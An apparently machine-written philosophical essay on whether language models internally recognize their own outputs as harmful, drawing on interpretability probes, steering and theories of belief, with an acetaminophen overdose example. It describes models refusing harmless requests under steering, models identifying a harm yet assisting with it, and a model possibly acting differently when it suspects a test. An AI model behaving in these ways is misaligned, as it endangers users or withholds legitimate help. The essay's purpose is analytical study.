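# What would justify saying that a language model recognizes its own output as harmful

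## What the claim says, and what can be measured

Developers train large language models to decline requests for dangerous material, but the training sometimes fails, and a model then writes something that could hurt people. Some researchers hold that in such cases the model internally recognizes that its own output is harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) examined models as they answered harmful requests whose wording hid their purpose. It concluded that a model "recognizes harmful content while it is generating that content", even when the model had failed to recognize the request as harmful, and that it "knows what it is producing". *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) similarly says that models "internally recognize the harmful nature of their own generations", and points to replies in which a model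 adds a warning to the harmful text it is writing.

The claim matters in practice because it affects what training a model needs. A model that lacks the information that a reply is dangerous needs to learn it, but if the model has that information and writes the reply anyway, training needs to make the information influence what the model does. Chua and colleagues designed a training method for that purpose. But "recognizes" is a word for something people do, and researchers apply it here based on numbers read from inside a program. Whether the word fits depends on what it means and what researchers can infer from those numbers.

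### How a model writes, and what researchers can read or change

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the program then adds a probable token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply takes hundreds of these steps. At each step, the model therefore receives the reply so far as input, just as it receives the user's question.

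The model's layers lie between the tokens and the probabilities. Each layer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and revises the list based on the tokens that came before. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that Chua and colleagues mainly studied, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so one can picture a token's activations at a given layer as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as harmfulness, appears to vary.

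The usual way to find a direction is subtraction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each set, and took the difference:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The subtraction picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets. That may be harmfulness, vocabulary, phrasing, or the fact that the model is about to decline one set and answer the other. Arditi and colleagues read their difference as a refusal direction. Later researchers took the same kind of difference at an earlier token and read it as harmfulness, so the label on a direction is an interpretation.

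A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers label texts as harmful or harmless, record the activations each text produces, and fit the probe to predict the label from those activations alone. If the probe also works on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information that correlates with the label. Millière and Buckner stress that this result shows little by itself, because a model may carry information that doesn't affect what it writes.

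Steering addresses this gap. While the model runs, the researcher either adds a multiple of the direction r to the activations (h′ = h + αr, where α sets the strength) or removes the activations' component along r, then observes how the output changes. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction to one model and asked it for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". A model's output can therefore include a judgment of harm even when nothing harmful is present.

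Models learn to refuse through training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then post-train it on sample conversations and human rankings of replies, including examples that teach it to decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the result in earlier ChatGPT models as a boundary between full compliance and outright refusal. Refusal is a behavior, and a model may refuse without recognizing harm, as in the yoga reply, where there was no harm to recognize. It may also recognize harm without refusing, which Chua and colleagues claim to have found.

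### The painkiller example

Suppose that an adult with a bad back asks a model how to take acetaminophen (paracetamol) over the next day. The model gives a friendly reply with a schedule of ordinary doses, set so close together that they add up to twice the daily maximum. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen* puts that maximum at 4,000 milligrams for an adult, counting every medicine that contains the drug, and warns that an overdose can cause severe liver damage and death. Symptoms may take several days to appear and may at first resemble flu. The reply contains no alarming words, and the danger comes from the total dose, which the reply need not state.

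Researchers produce text of this kind on purpose. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) generates bad medical advice using instructions that require text that "sounds competent and calm" and never signals that it is wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, compares cartoonishly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, with subtly wrong advice that has more technical detail and is harder to spot.

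Models also make such mistakes without special training. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved taking 2,000 milligrams of acetaminophen twice a day, which meets the daily limit of 4,000 milligrams but is double the single-dose limit each time.

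A model might write the painkiller reply because it has the dose limit wrong or adds up the doses incorrectly, in which case it would not have recognized the reply as harmful. It might also get both right and write the schedule anyway. The text would be the same in either case, so researchers look for evidence in the model's activations and in its answers to further questions.

### Four readings of the claim

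"The model recognizes that its own output is harmful" has at least four readings, and different measurements bear on each.

| Reading | What the model would have to take to be so | What bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user is asking for something harmful | Activations at the end of the request, before any reply exists |
| Text | This reply is dangerous, whoever wrote it | Activations during the reply, or a verdict on the finished text |
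| Authorship | This reply is dangerous and I am producing it | Differences in how the model treats its own text and other text |
| Stopping | This reply is dangerous, so I should stop | Breaking off, correcting or warning, where the danger is what prompts it |

In the painkiller case, the question is innocent and only the answer is dangerous. In other cases, one cannot tell from the wording whether a request is harmful. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper by Yuan and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. In response to this problem, OpenAI stopped training models to sort requests and penalized unsafe replies instead, so that the reply is judged rather than the request.

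Chua and colleagues also distinguish the two, and they base their statement about recognition during generation on activations from the reply. They obtained their direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones. That comparison can support at most the text reading. It does not address who is writing, so the phrase "knows what it is producing" goes further than the measurement.

That step is a real one, and John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) illustrates it with a story. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. According to Cohen (2008), in *Perry*, he believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he kept walking. He formed the belief "I am making a mess", which gives a person reason to look in his own cart, only when he realized that he was that shopper. A model might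 likewise classify its own passage as dangerous just as it would classify a stranger's, without recognizing the passage as its own.

Post-trained models make narrower, more confident predictions after text they wrote themselves than after text from other models, and *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found this even when every model wrote as a pirate or as a scientist. The paper attributes the difference to how likely and how familiar the text is to the model, which need not involve anything like "I wrote this". Direct tests of whether models recognize their own text have given mixed results. According to the survey of earlier work in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), GPT-4 reliably told its own text from human writing, but ten leading models in another test tended to credit text to well-known model families regardless of its source, and some apparent successes came from models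 claiming whichever text they rated higher. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers somewhat stronger evidence that models can partly tell an output they intended from one they did not by checking it against their earlier activations. Even so, the authorship reading requires a single state that represents both the danger of the text and the model's authorship of it, not just a sense of authorship.

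As for stopping, models often identify a harm and assist with it anyway. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the share of cases in which a model did both ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. The paper calls this hypocrisy, which assumes that the same judgment was involved in identifying the harm and in assisting with it. That is open to doubt, because *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing much of a model's capacity to write harmful text left its capacity to explain harm largely intact. People, too, can judge that they should stop and still carry on, so a model's failure to stop is evidence against the reading of the claim that involves stopping but doesn't refute it.

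### During the writing or afterwards

Suppose the researcher now gives the painkiller reply back to the model and asks whether it is harmful, and the model says yes. This is self-classification, in which the model judges its own output in words or on a scale. The model now has the whole text and a question that directs it to look for harm, neither of which it had while writing. This answer shows that the model can classify such a text when asked, but not whether it did anything similar while writing the schedule.

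Philosophers draw a related distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and standing the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that believing something need not involve actively reflecting on it. The two can conflict. Schwitzgebel (2008) argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that when people sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal but often act as though they were not, their judgment in the moment diverges from their settled dispositions.

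A language model's standing ability to recognize harmful output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which ordinarily stay the same through a conversation. A passing state of recognition consists of the activations at a particular token, which the model computes anew for each token. Asking the model about its reply afterwards tests the ability. Probes and directions applied while the model writes the reply are meant to measure the passing state, and a claim about recognition "while generating" needs that kind of evidence.

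The word "while" also needs care. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of a reply, roughly a sentence or two. This may be enough for a reply that is harmful from its first line. But the first 32 tokens of the painkiller schedule could contain only a greeting and a safe first dose, and the schedule could become dangerous some lines later, when the doses add up. A signal in those opening tokens would have to reflect what the model was going to write, since it would not yet have written anything harmful.

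### Why harm is harder to read than topic or tone

A probe can detect a text's topic or hostility largely from its vocabulary and phrasing. A passage about medicine, for example, uses medical terms. The painkiller reply has the same topic and tone as a correct reply, but the two differ in their effect on the liver of a person who follows them.

Whether a dose causes harm also depends on the person taking it. *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning*, a study of intensive-care patients, notes that even therapeutic doses can injure the livers of susceptible people. The FDA tells anyone who has a history of liver disease, or who has three or more alcoholic drinks a day, to speak to a doctor. In *MedGuardBench* (2026), whether a proposed prescription is safe depends on the patient's age, other medicines, alcohol use or kidney function. A correct dosing schedule can therefore be harmful advice for some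 readers. The dangerous total can also appear in a leaflet that tells people never to take it.

Whether an output counts as harmful also depends on whose standard applies. The 4,000 milligrams is a general daily maximum. According to Kousar and colleagues, the label limit is 3,000 for Extra Strength Tylenol and 3,250 for Regular Strength, so advice to take 3,500 in a day exceeds both label limits but not the general maximum. Developers' policies add considerations that no label contains. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, Anthropic asks the model to weigh how probable, severe and widespread a harm would be, whether the person consented, and how vulnerable the people involved are, all against the benefits of answering. One of the document's hard cases is a doctor who asks about maximum medication doses. On this view, judging whether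 an output is harmful means weighing these factors, and two careful judges might weigh them differently.

A probe is trained on labels that people assign, and it can match those labels using any feature that correlates with them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes for malicious requests and found that they relied mainly on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. Such a probe would probably miss the painkiller reply and flag the warning leaflet. If every harmful text in a test set also sounds harmful, the results can't show whether a probe detects the danger or only the alarming words.

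A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to apply it. When Kousar and colleagues supplied the dosing rules along with the question, all eight models became more accurate overall, but the median change in their rate of approving prohibited doses was zero. They write that "knowing the rule is not enough"; the model also has to apply it to the specific doses and times in the question.

### Three accounts of recognition

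How much of this a model must do to count as recognizing harm is a philosophical question. Three possible answers resemble positions that Millière and Buckner describe in the wider debate over whether language models have beliefs and mean what they write. On the behavioural account, a model recognizes the painkiller reply as harmful if it behaves across many situations as we would expect of something that took the reply to be harmful. On the representational account, the model must have an internal state that carries the information that the reply is harmful and guides its behaviour accordingly. On the inferentialist account, the model must grasp reasons. It must be able to infer that the reply is harmful from facts about the dose and the liver, and then infer what follows from that verdict and what the verdict rules out.

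## The behavioural account: recognition as a pattern of conduct

People usually judge whether someone has recognized a danger by what that person does. If a pharmacist reads the painkiller schedule, stops the patient from leaving with it and writes a safe one, we can say the pharmacist recognized the danger without examining the pharmacist's brain. The behavioural account holds that recognizing harm consists in being disposed to act, speak and react in such ways, so the conduct is more than evidence of recognition.

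The account is most persuasive when a model's conduct doesn't match its internal signals. If a model's activations separated dangerous schedules from safe ones perfectly, but it never warned anyone and approved the dangerous schedule whenever a user asked about it, it would be odd to say that the model recognized the danger. The signal wouldn't affect anything it did. If another model warned and corrected reliably in every setting, but researchers could find no such signal inside it, most people would conclude that the researchers had looked in the wrong place. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, adds that theories requiring a particular kind of internal representation assume too much about how a mind is built. That worry is stronger for language models, which nobody built to resemble a brain in detail.

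Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops the idea for belief, and it also applies to recognition in the sense of taking a text to be harmful. An object has a disposition if it will, or probably will, enter a certain state under certain conditions. Salt is soluble, for example, because it tends to dissolve in water. A belief is a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, which Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will say so when asked, look there when they want one, be surprised to find none, and infer that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief.

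Researchers can test a language model's dispositions to behave and to draw inferences. But the stereotype also includes experiences, such as feeling surprise, and nobody has established that models have any. Schwitzgebel wrote the account for human beings and gives experience a central place in it, partly to cover imagined creatures who have beliefs about the weather but can never act on them. A model, by contrast, acts but may have no experiences, so it might match the stereotype less fully than a person does. The account doesn't exclude models for that reason, and how much the gap matters depends on why one is asking. For example, someone deciding whether to rely on a model's dosing advice has little reason to care whether it feels alarm.

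### The pattern in the painkiller case

Suppose the friendly reply tells a healthy adult to take 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen every three hours, or 8,000 milligrams a day. A model that takes this reply to be dangerous should have most of the following dispositions.

| If this happens | The model tends to |
|---|---|
| The user says they are about to start | Warn them and correct the schedule |
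| The user asks for the same schedule as a neat chart | Decline to repeat it, or fix the intervals first |
| A stranger's message contains the same schedule | Judge it dangerous too |
| The interval becomes six hours, or the dose 500 milligrams | Withdraw the objection, since the total is now 4,000 |
| The interval is six hours, but the user also takes a cold remedy containing the drug | Object again |
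| A leaflet quotes the schedule as an example of an overdose | Leave the leaflet alone |
| The user followed the schedule yesterday and feels fine | Urge them to get medical help anyway |

The list has to be long because believing something involves more than saying it, a point Schwitzgebel takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Believing that the ice is dangerously thin also involves skating warily, imagining disasters and warning other skaters. Refusal is only one item on such a list, so the behavioural account would not count the refusal over yoga as recognition unless a good deal of other conduct matched it.

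The obvious rival explanation is that the model reacts to wording rather than danger. A model that reacted only to the word "overdose" would get both the leaflet and the calm schedule wrong. Researchers can check for this by changing one thing at a time. A model that tracks the danger should change its verdict when they replace "three hours" with "six hours", but not when they describe the same doses in soothing or alarming language. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) recommends paraphrasing test questions and running each several times, because a single output is a poor estimate of what a model can do.

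### Recognition as a prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a related view by asking what purpose talk of beliefs serves. *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behavior people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. A person could predict a language model's next word by carrying out its arithmetic, which is the physical stance, or from what its developers trained it to do, which is the design stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the model as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them, and so predicts that if it believes the schedule is dangerous and wants the user to stay well, it will warn them.

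Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an objective internal fact, like whether they have a virus, and observers can often guess it correctly. On the second, it is more like whether they have style or talent. Dennett leans towards this second, interpretive view but holds that the patterns it picks out are real. In one of his examples, a Martian charts the physical paths of everything involved, while an Earthling predicts the same outcome from what the people believe and want. To anyone without this intentional strategy, the Earthling's success would look miraculous. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that how well the stance models a given system for a given observer is an objective fact.

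On this account, we are justified in saying that a model recognizes its own output as harmful only if that claim predicts the model's conduct better than a simpler description does. If "it refuses when alarming words appear" predicts the results in the table equally well, those results give us no reason to say "recognizes".

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces a term that lets us predict a model's behavior without settling what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists such as Dennett offer much the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief and leaves open whether models also have beliefs. Similarly, a researcher could say that a model quasi-recognizes the painkiller reply as dangerous. The researcher would then be making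 a prediction about what the model will do next, which could be right or wrong, while leaving open whether it really understands.

Some critics think the new term applies too easily. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions, would quasi-desire to know more about them. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a current model doesn't feel like a matter of degree, and he thinks philosophers must eventually decide which systems have the real thing. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, likewise argues that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. The objection is strongest when the pattern of behaviour is limited. ELIZA could keep a conversation going, but it would fail most of the tests in the table because it couldn't tell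 a three-hour interval from a six-hour one.

Quasi-recognition also supports the claim at issue less than it may seem to. Chua and colleagues rely on activations, but quasi-beliefs depend on conduct, and the most conspicuous conduct in the cases they studied was compliance.

### Coherent answers

One can ask whether a model has beliefs at all before asking what it believes. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) notes that tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, although the snow knows nothing. Unlike other states that carry information, a belief is defective if it is false. The paper argues that a model trained only to continue text has no beliefs, because its internal states succeed whenever they help to match the text, whether or not the text is true. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and the model is then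 subject to norms of coherence, such as not believing both a statement and its negation.

To apply these norms to degrees of confidence, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement p from its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability that the model assigns to assenting answers such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for dissenting ones. The formula leaves out evasions. Suppose that, when asked whether the painkiller schedule is dangerous, a model assigns 54% to assent, 6% to dissent and the rest to answers such as "ask your doctor". Its credence that the schedule is dangerous is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. If it splits evenly between assent and dissent when asked whether the schedule is *not* dangerous, its credence in that claim is 0.5. The two credences then add up to 1.4, although credences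 in a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce gives the reason to call this a fault. One can score credences by their squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower is better. Credences of 0.9 that the schedule is dangerous and 0.5 that it isn't score 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 if it is dangerous and 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 if it isn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate in either case. Joyce showed that something similar holds for any credences that break the laws of probability.

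We can reasonably expect this kind of coherence from a model that supposedly recognizes harm, and it is easy to check. But the check covers only what the model says when questioned. Hofweber and colleagues call the result "revealed belief" and accept that their method fails for a model able to lie. They also warn that incoherent answers are hard to interpret, because a model trained on contradictory text may be reproducing the contradictions faithfully.

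### Which dispositions should count

A language model's conduct now includes much more than answering questions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Their best evidence in favor comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test the code, and try again when a plan fails. It seems natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the state of the code. The evidence against is that users set the agents' goals, each session begins without memory of the last, and post-training may leave a mix of competing tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

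They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, since a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behavior. They consider the reply that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the instance playing chess has no interest in poetry. Chalmers similarly argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the thread of memory in one conversation. This approach still allows us to attribute beliefs and desires, but only to an agent within a single conversation. If the agent that wrote the painkiller reply exists only in that conversation, then the model's condemnation of the reply in a new conversation is evidence about a different agent.

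Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that the shifting outputs may come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. This reply still treats the model as a single believer, but it makes the model's statements about harm weaker evidence of what it believes, because any of them might be an attempt to please.

Schwitzgebel's treatment of exceptions is a more precise way to handle variation. Dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any, because he is stingy or because a gunman has told him to keep quiet. Such a failure is excused if it is confined to the unusual circumstance and the rest of the pattern would return once that circumstance ended. Similarly, a model's failure to give a warning is excused if a developer has limited it to one-line answers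 and it warns when the limit is removed. There is no such excuse for a model that approves the schedule in an ordinary conversation with all the doses in view.

Many real failures fall between these cases. Schwitzgebel imagines that Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't know that Budweiser is beer. A model that has written out eight doses without adding them up is in a similar position, as are the models that kept approving prohibited doses after Kousar and colleagues gave them the rules. It is unclear whether to call this recognition with a gap in reasoning or no recognition at all. Excuses also need a limit, and Schwitzgebel would roughly reject any that make the generalization useless. If "the user asked for it" excused every harmful reply, we could say that any model recognizes harm, but we couldn't use that to predict its behaviour.

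What counts as recognition also depends partly on why someone is making the claim. A company that uses a model to screen finished text cares mainly about the model's answers to direct questions, whereas one that lets the model advise patients needs it to notice danger unprompted. To support a general claim that a model recognizes harm, the pattern should hold in both uses. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it has.

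Schwitzgebel argues that judgment is a momentary event but belief never is, so a dispositional account also fits poorly with a claim about what happens *while* a model writes. Researchers can partly address this by stopping the painkiller reply after the third dose and continuing the same unfinished text many times, sometimes adding a question, sometimes changing a dose and sometimes changing nothing. This would show what the model was disposed to do at that point, which nobody can measure so directly in a person. If the danger affected only the continuations that followed an added question, the evidence would favor an ability to recognize harm when asked over recognition during the writing.

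### Rival explanations of the same conduct

Even a complete record of behavior might fit several sets of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which says that someone believes p if they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if p were true. Desire is similarly defined in terms of belief, so an interpreter can change either one and still fit the behavior by adjusting the other. For example, a model that writes the dangerous schedule and adds a line of caution may believe the schedule is dangerous but want above all to comply. It may instead believe the schedule is safe and add cautions to anything medical. Or it may believe that the schedule is dangerous but that the user is a tester who will never take the pills.

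*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises this problem, which goes back to W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, as an objection to Chalmers's hope of a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's beliefs and desires. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit equally well, there may be no unique record to recover, and the log will depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract suggests either giving up the interpretivist approach or defending constraints of rationality or behavior strict enough to leave one answer.

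In practice, further tests can distinguish between many of these explanations. A model that adds cautions out of habit will add them to safe schedules too. One that is playing along with a tester should behave differently when nothing suggests a test, and one that is mainly disposed to comply should correct the schedule if the user asks for the safest possible advice. Some rival explanations may still fit the results of every test. Dennett accepts that no deeper fact would then decide between them, though he thinks such ties are very unlikely. People who find that answer unsatisfying have a reason to look inside the model.

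Friedman and Duede reply that examining a model's internals doesn't remove the need to study its behaviour. They distinguish believing a statement from accepting it, which means treating it as a basis for action whether or not one believes it. A model might accept that the schedule is dangerous because its developer's policy classifies it that way. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, so researchers can tell them apart by varying the evidence and the stakes. Existing probes are too coarse to distinguish the two.

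Friedman and Duede draw an analogy with weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists mapped this response by applying signals to a fish's whole body. They realized only after watching fish catch prey that whole-body signals mostly came from other fish and that prey produced narrow, local ones. They then found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, a direction labeled "harm" in a model's internal states might track danger, policy breaches or text that human raters dislike, and researchers can tell which only by testing cases where these differ. They therefore need to study behavior to interpret internal states. This doesn't establish the stronger thesis that recognition consists in behavior, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that it does.

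### Calling a reply harmful and writing it anyway

Models often identify a harm and still assist with it, as the experiments described earlier found. The behavioural account gives no simple answer about whether such a model recognizes the harm, because only part of its conduct fits recognition. Schwitzgebel faces the same problem with his example of Juliet, a professor who argues that the races are equally intelligent but is regularly surprised when a Black student makes an insightful comment. Other philosophers have said that she believes the races are equally intelligent but has contrary habits, that she really believes the opposite, that she believes both, or that she switches between the two beliefs.

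Schwitzgebel objects to the view that Juliet switches between believing and not believing that the races are equal, because she can have a biased reaction at the very moment she judges them equal. He concludes that she is in between believing and not believing. The same objection applies to the view that a model switches, recognizing a danger when questioned and failing to recognize it when writing. A model might do this, but it can also put a warning and the dangerous schedule in one reply. Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to a computer that runs well except after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when lending it to a child for games and unstable when a friend needs to print a dissertation, but an accurate description gives the conditions under which it crashes.

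Being in between is different from being unsure. When asked, the model is quite confident that the schedule is dangerous, with a credence of 0.9, yet it may write the schedule as fluently as if it were safe. A credence of 0.6 would describe neither its answer nor its writing. Schwitzgebel mentions that people, too, can answer a yes-or-no question correctly but fail to act on the answer when nothing prompts them. In his example, Ben reads that a bridge has closed and realizes that he needs another route, but drives towards the bridge the next morning.

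Some mixed conduct can be explained more simply by what the agent wants. Schwitzgebel's Harold doesn't warn other skaters about thin ice because he would like to see them fall in, and this doesn't count at all against his believing that the ice is thin. Similarly, a model that writes the schedule because it aims to comply at any cost might fully recognize the danger, unless recognizing harm necessarily brings some motive to avoid it. This explanation needs evidence of the aim from other conduct, because otherwise one could invent a suitable desire for every harmful reply.

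Schwitzgebel thinks his account handles in-between cases better than representational accounts do, but Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Schwitzgebel grants that an internal representation might play only part of the role that belief requires, so both accounts allow for partial recognition. They differ over what remains to be found out once someone has described all of Juliet's dispositions. For Schwitzgebel, there is no further fact about what she believes, although one can still investigate why her dispositions conflict. Developers need to investigate this because the right training depends on whether the model never worked out the total or worked it out but the result didn't affect its behaviour.

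## The representational account: recognition as an internal state that does work

Suppose two models write the same painkiller schedule. The first never adds up the doses. The second computes that they total 8,000 milligrams a day, and this leads it to leave out the total, which keeps the reply reassuring. On the representational account, the second model recognizes that the reply is dangerous and the first doesn't, because only the second has an internal state that stands for the danger and affects what it writes. The account doesn't require the second model to refuse, warn anyone or admit the danger when asked.

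### Why conduct may not settle the matter

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping his hoof fourteen times when asked for seven times two, but he was picking up unintended cues from people who knew the answer. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses the story to argue that how a system reaches its answers matters to whether it understands them. Investigators exposed Hans with further tests of his behavior, so a defender of the behavioral account can accept the story. A harder case for that defender is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. It would warn about every dangerous schedule and approve every safe one, but only by looking up sentences. Anyone who denies that this machine recognizes danger must think that recognition depends partly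 on what happens inside a system.

Failure is as hard to interpret as success. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road, or had a habit of turning right that happened to work. She could also have a good map and still fail because of roadworks. Similarly, a model that complies with a dangerous request may represent the danger correctly, while a trained tendency to comply blocks the warning that would otherwise follow.

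Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more practical reason to examine a model's internal states. Researchers can offer a person bets to find out what the person believes, but this doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect winnings. They can, however, read and change every number in the model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though coding agents have weakened that part of the argument. They accept that belief doesn't generally require an internal representation of truth, so their argument supports using internal states as evidence. The stronger claim, that recognition consists in such a state, rests on cases like Block's machine.

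### Carrying information

Goldstein and Levinstein note that a thermometer carries information about temperature, as smoke does about fire. The thermometer's casing does too, because it expands very slightly in the heat. Someone with a precise enough instrument could work out the temperature from the casing, but the thermometer doesn't use this expansion.

Yetman defines information as a reduction in uncertainty. If R is a model's internal state and D is whether its reply is dangerous, then

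I(R; D) = H(D) − H(D | R)

H(D) is the uncertainty about D, measured in bits, and H(D | R) is the uncertainty that remains after learning R. If half of all replies are dangerous, H(D) is 1 bit. A state that indicates the right answer 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe replies leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. Any amount above zero satisfies Yetman's first condition for representation. The measure is also symmetrical, so the danger of the reply carries as much information about the activations as they carry about the danger, although nobody would conclude that the danger represents the activations.

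In the painkiller case, the written doses and intervals determine the total, so activations computed from those words can carry information about the danger before the model has added anything up. A complicated enough probe might do the addition itself. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which you can surely follow the clues if a child can, but not necessarily if a very clever person can. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes, because their success suggests that later layers of the model could also read the information.

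### Representing

Yetman also requires more of a representation than information the system can use. Using that information must enable reliable behavior related to what the state represents, and the state must help cause that behavior. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works. A driver uses it to find streets, so it represents the streets and not the ink. If the driver only used it to mop up spilled milk, its usefulness wouldn't depend on the streets printed on it.

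The same distinction applies to a direction in a model's activations. If removing a supposed harm direction caused only spelling mistakes, the direction would affect the model's output, but this would not be evidence that it represents harm. Causal use is the condition that a representation affects the model's behavior in the way we would expect from its supposed content.

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state that indicates something comes to represent it when a system recruits that state to control something because of what it indicates. In Grzankowski's example, a thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, and an engineer has placed the strip so that its bending closes a circuit and starts the boiler. The casing may respond to temperature just as reliably, but nobody has given it anything to control. Learning can recruit an indicator without an engineer. If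 an animal gets food by reaching upwards when fruit hangs overhead, an inner state that correlates with the fruit can come to trigger the reaching.

Grzankowski suggests that training might do the same in a language model. Post-training rewards a model for declining dangerous requests, so it could recruit a state that indicates danger and connect it to refusal. A model could plausibly acquire a representation of harm this way. But if training shaped only the decision to refuse at the outset, a state that tracks danger ten lines into the reply may have no function, like the casing, and so may not represent harm. If the signal that Chua and colleagues found did not influence what the model wrote until they trained the model to use it, then on Dretske's account the training turned an indicator into a representation, and the untrained model did not represent its reply as harmful.

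### Believing

A model could represent danger without representing its own reply as harmful. For instance, it might use a representation of danger only to choose between the words "dose" and "overdose". To believe that its reply is harmful, it would need something closer to the internal tag that Herrmann and Levinstein describe for truth. This tag marks a sentence as true or false, and the model uses it, along with other information, to work out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions concern truth, but each suggests a test for a harmfulness direction.

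**Accuracy.** The state should be accurate, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well, and a state that was usually wrong couldn't do that. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy only on matters where the model can be expected to know the answer. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. A test for harm should also start with settled cases, such as a schedule that doubles the daily maximum, and leave out cases on which careful judges disagree.

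In settled cases, harm tends to coincide with other properties, such as being forbidden by developers or condemned by nearly everyone. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem with probes for truth. They examined probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected some feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

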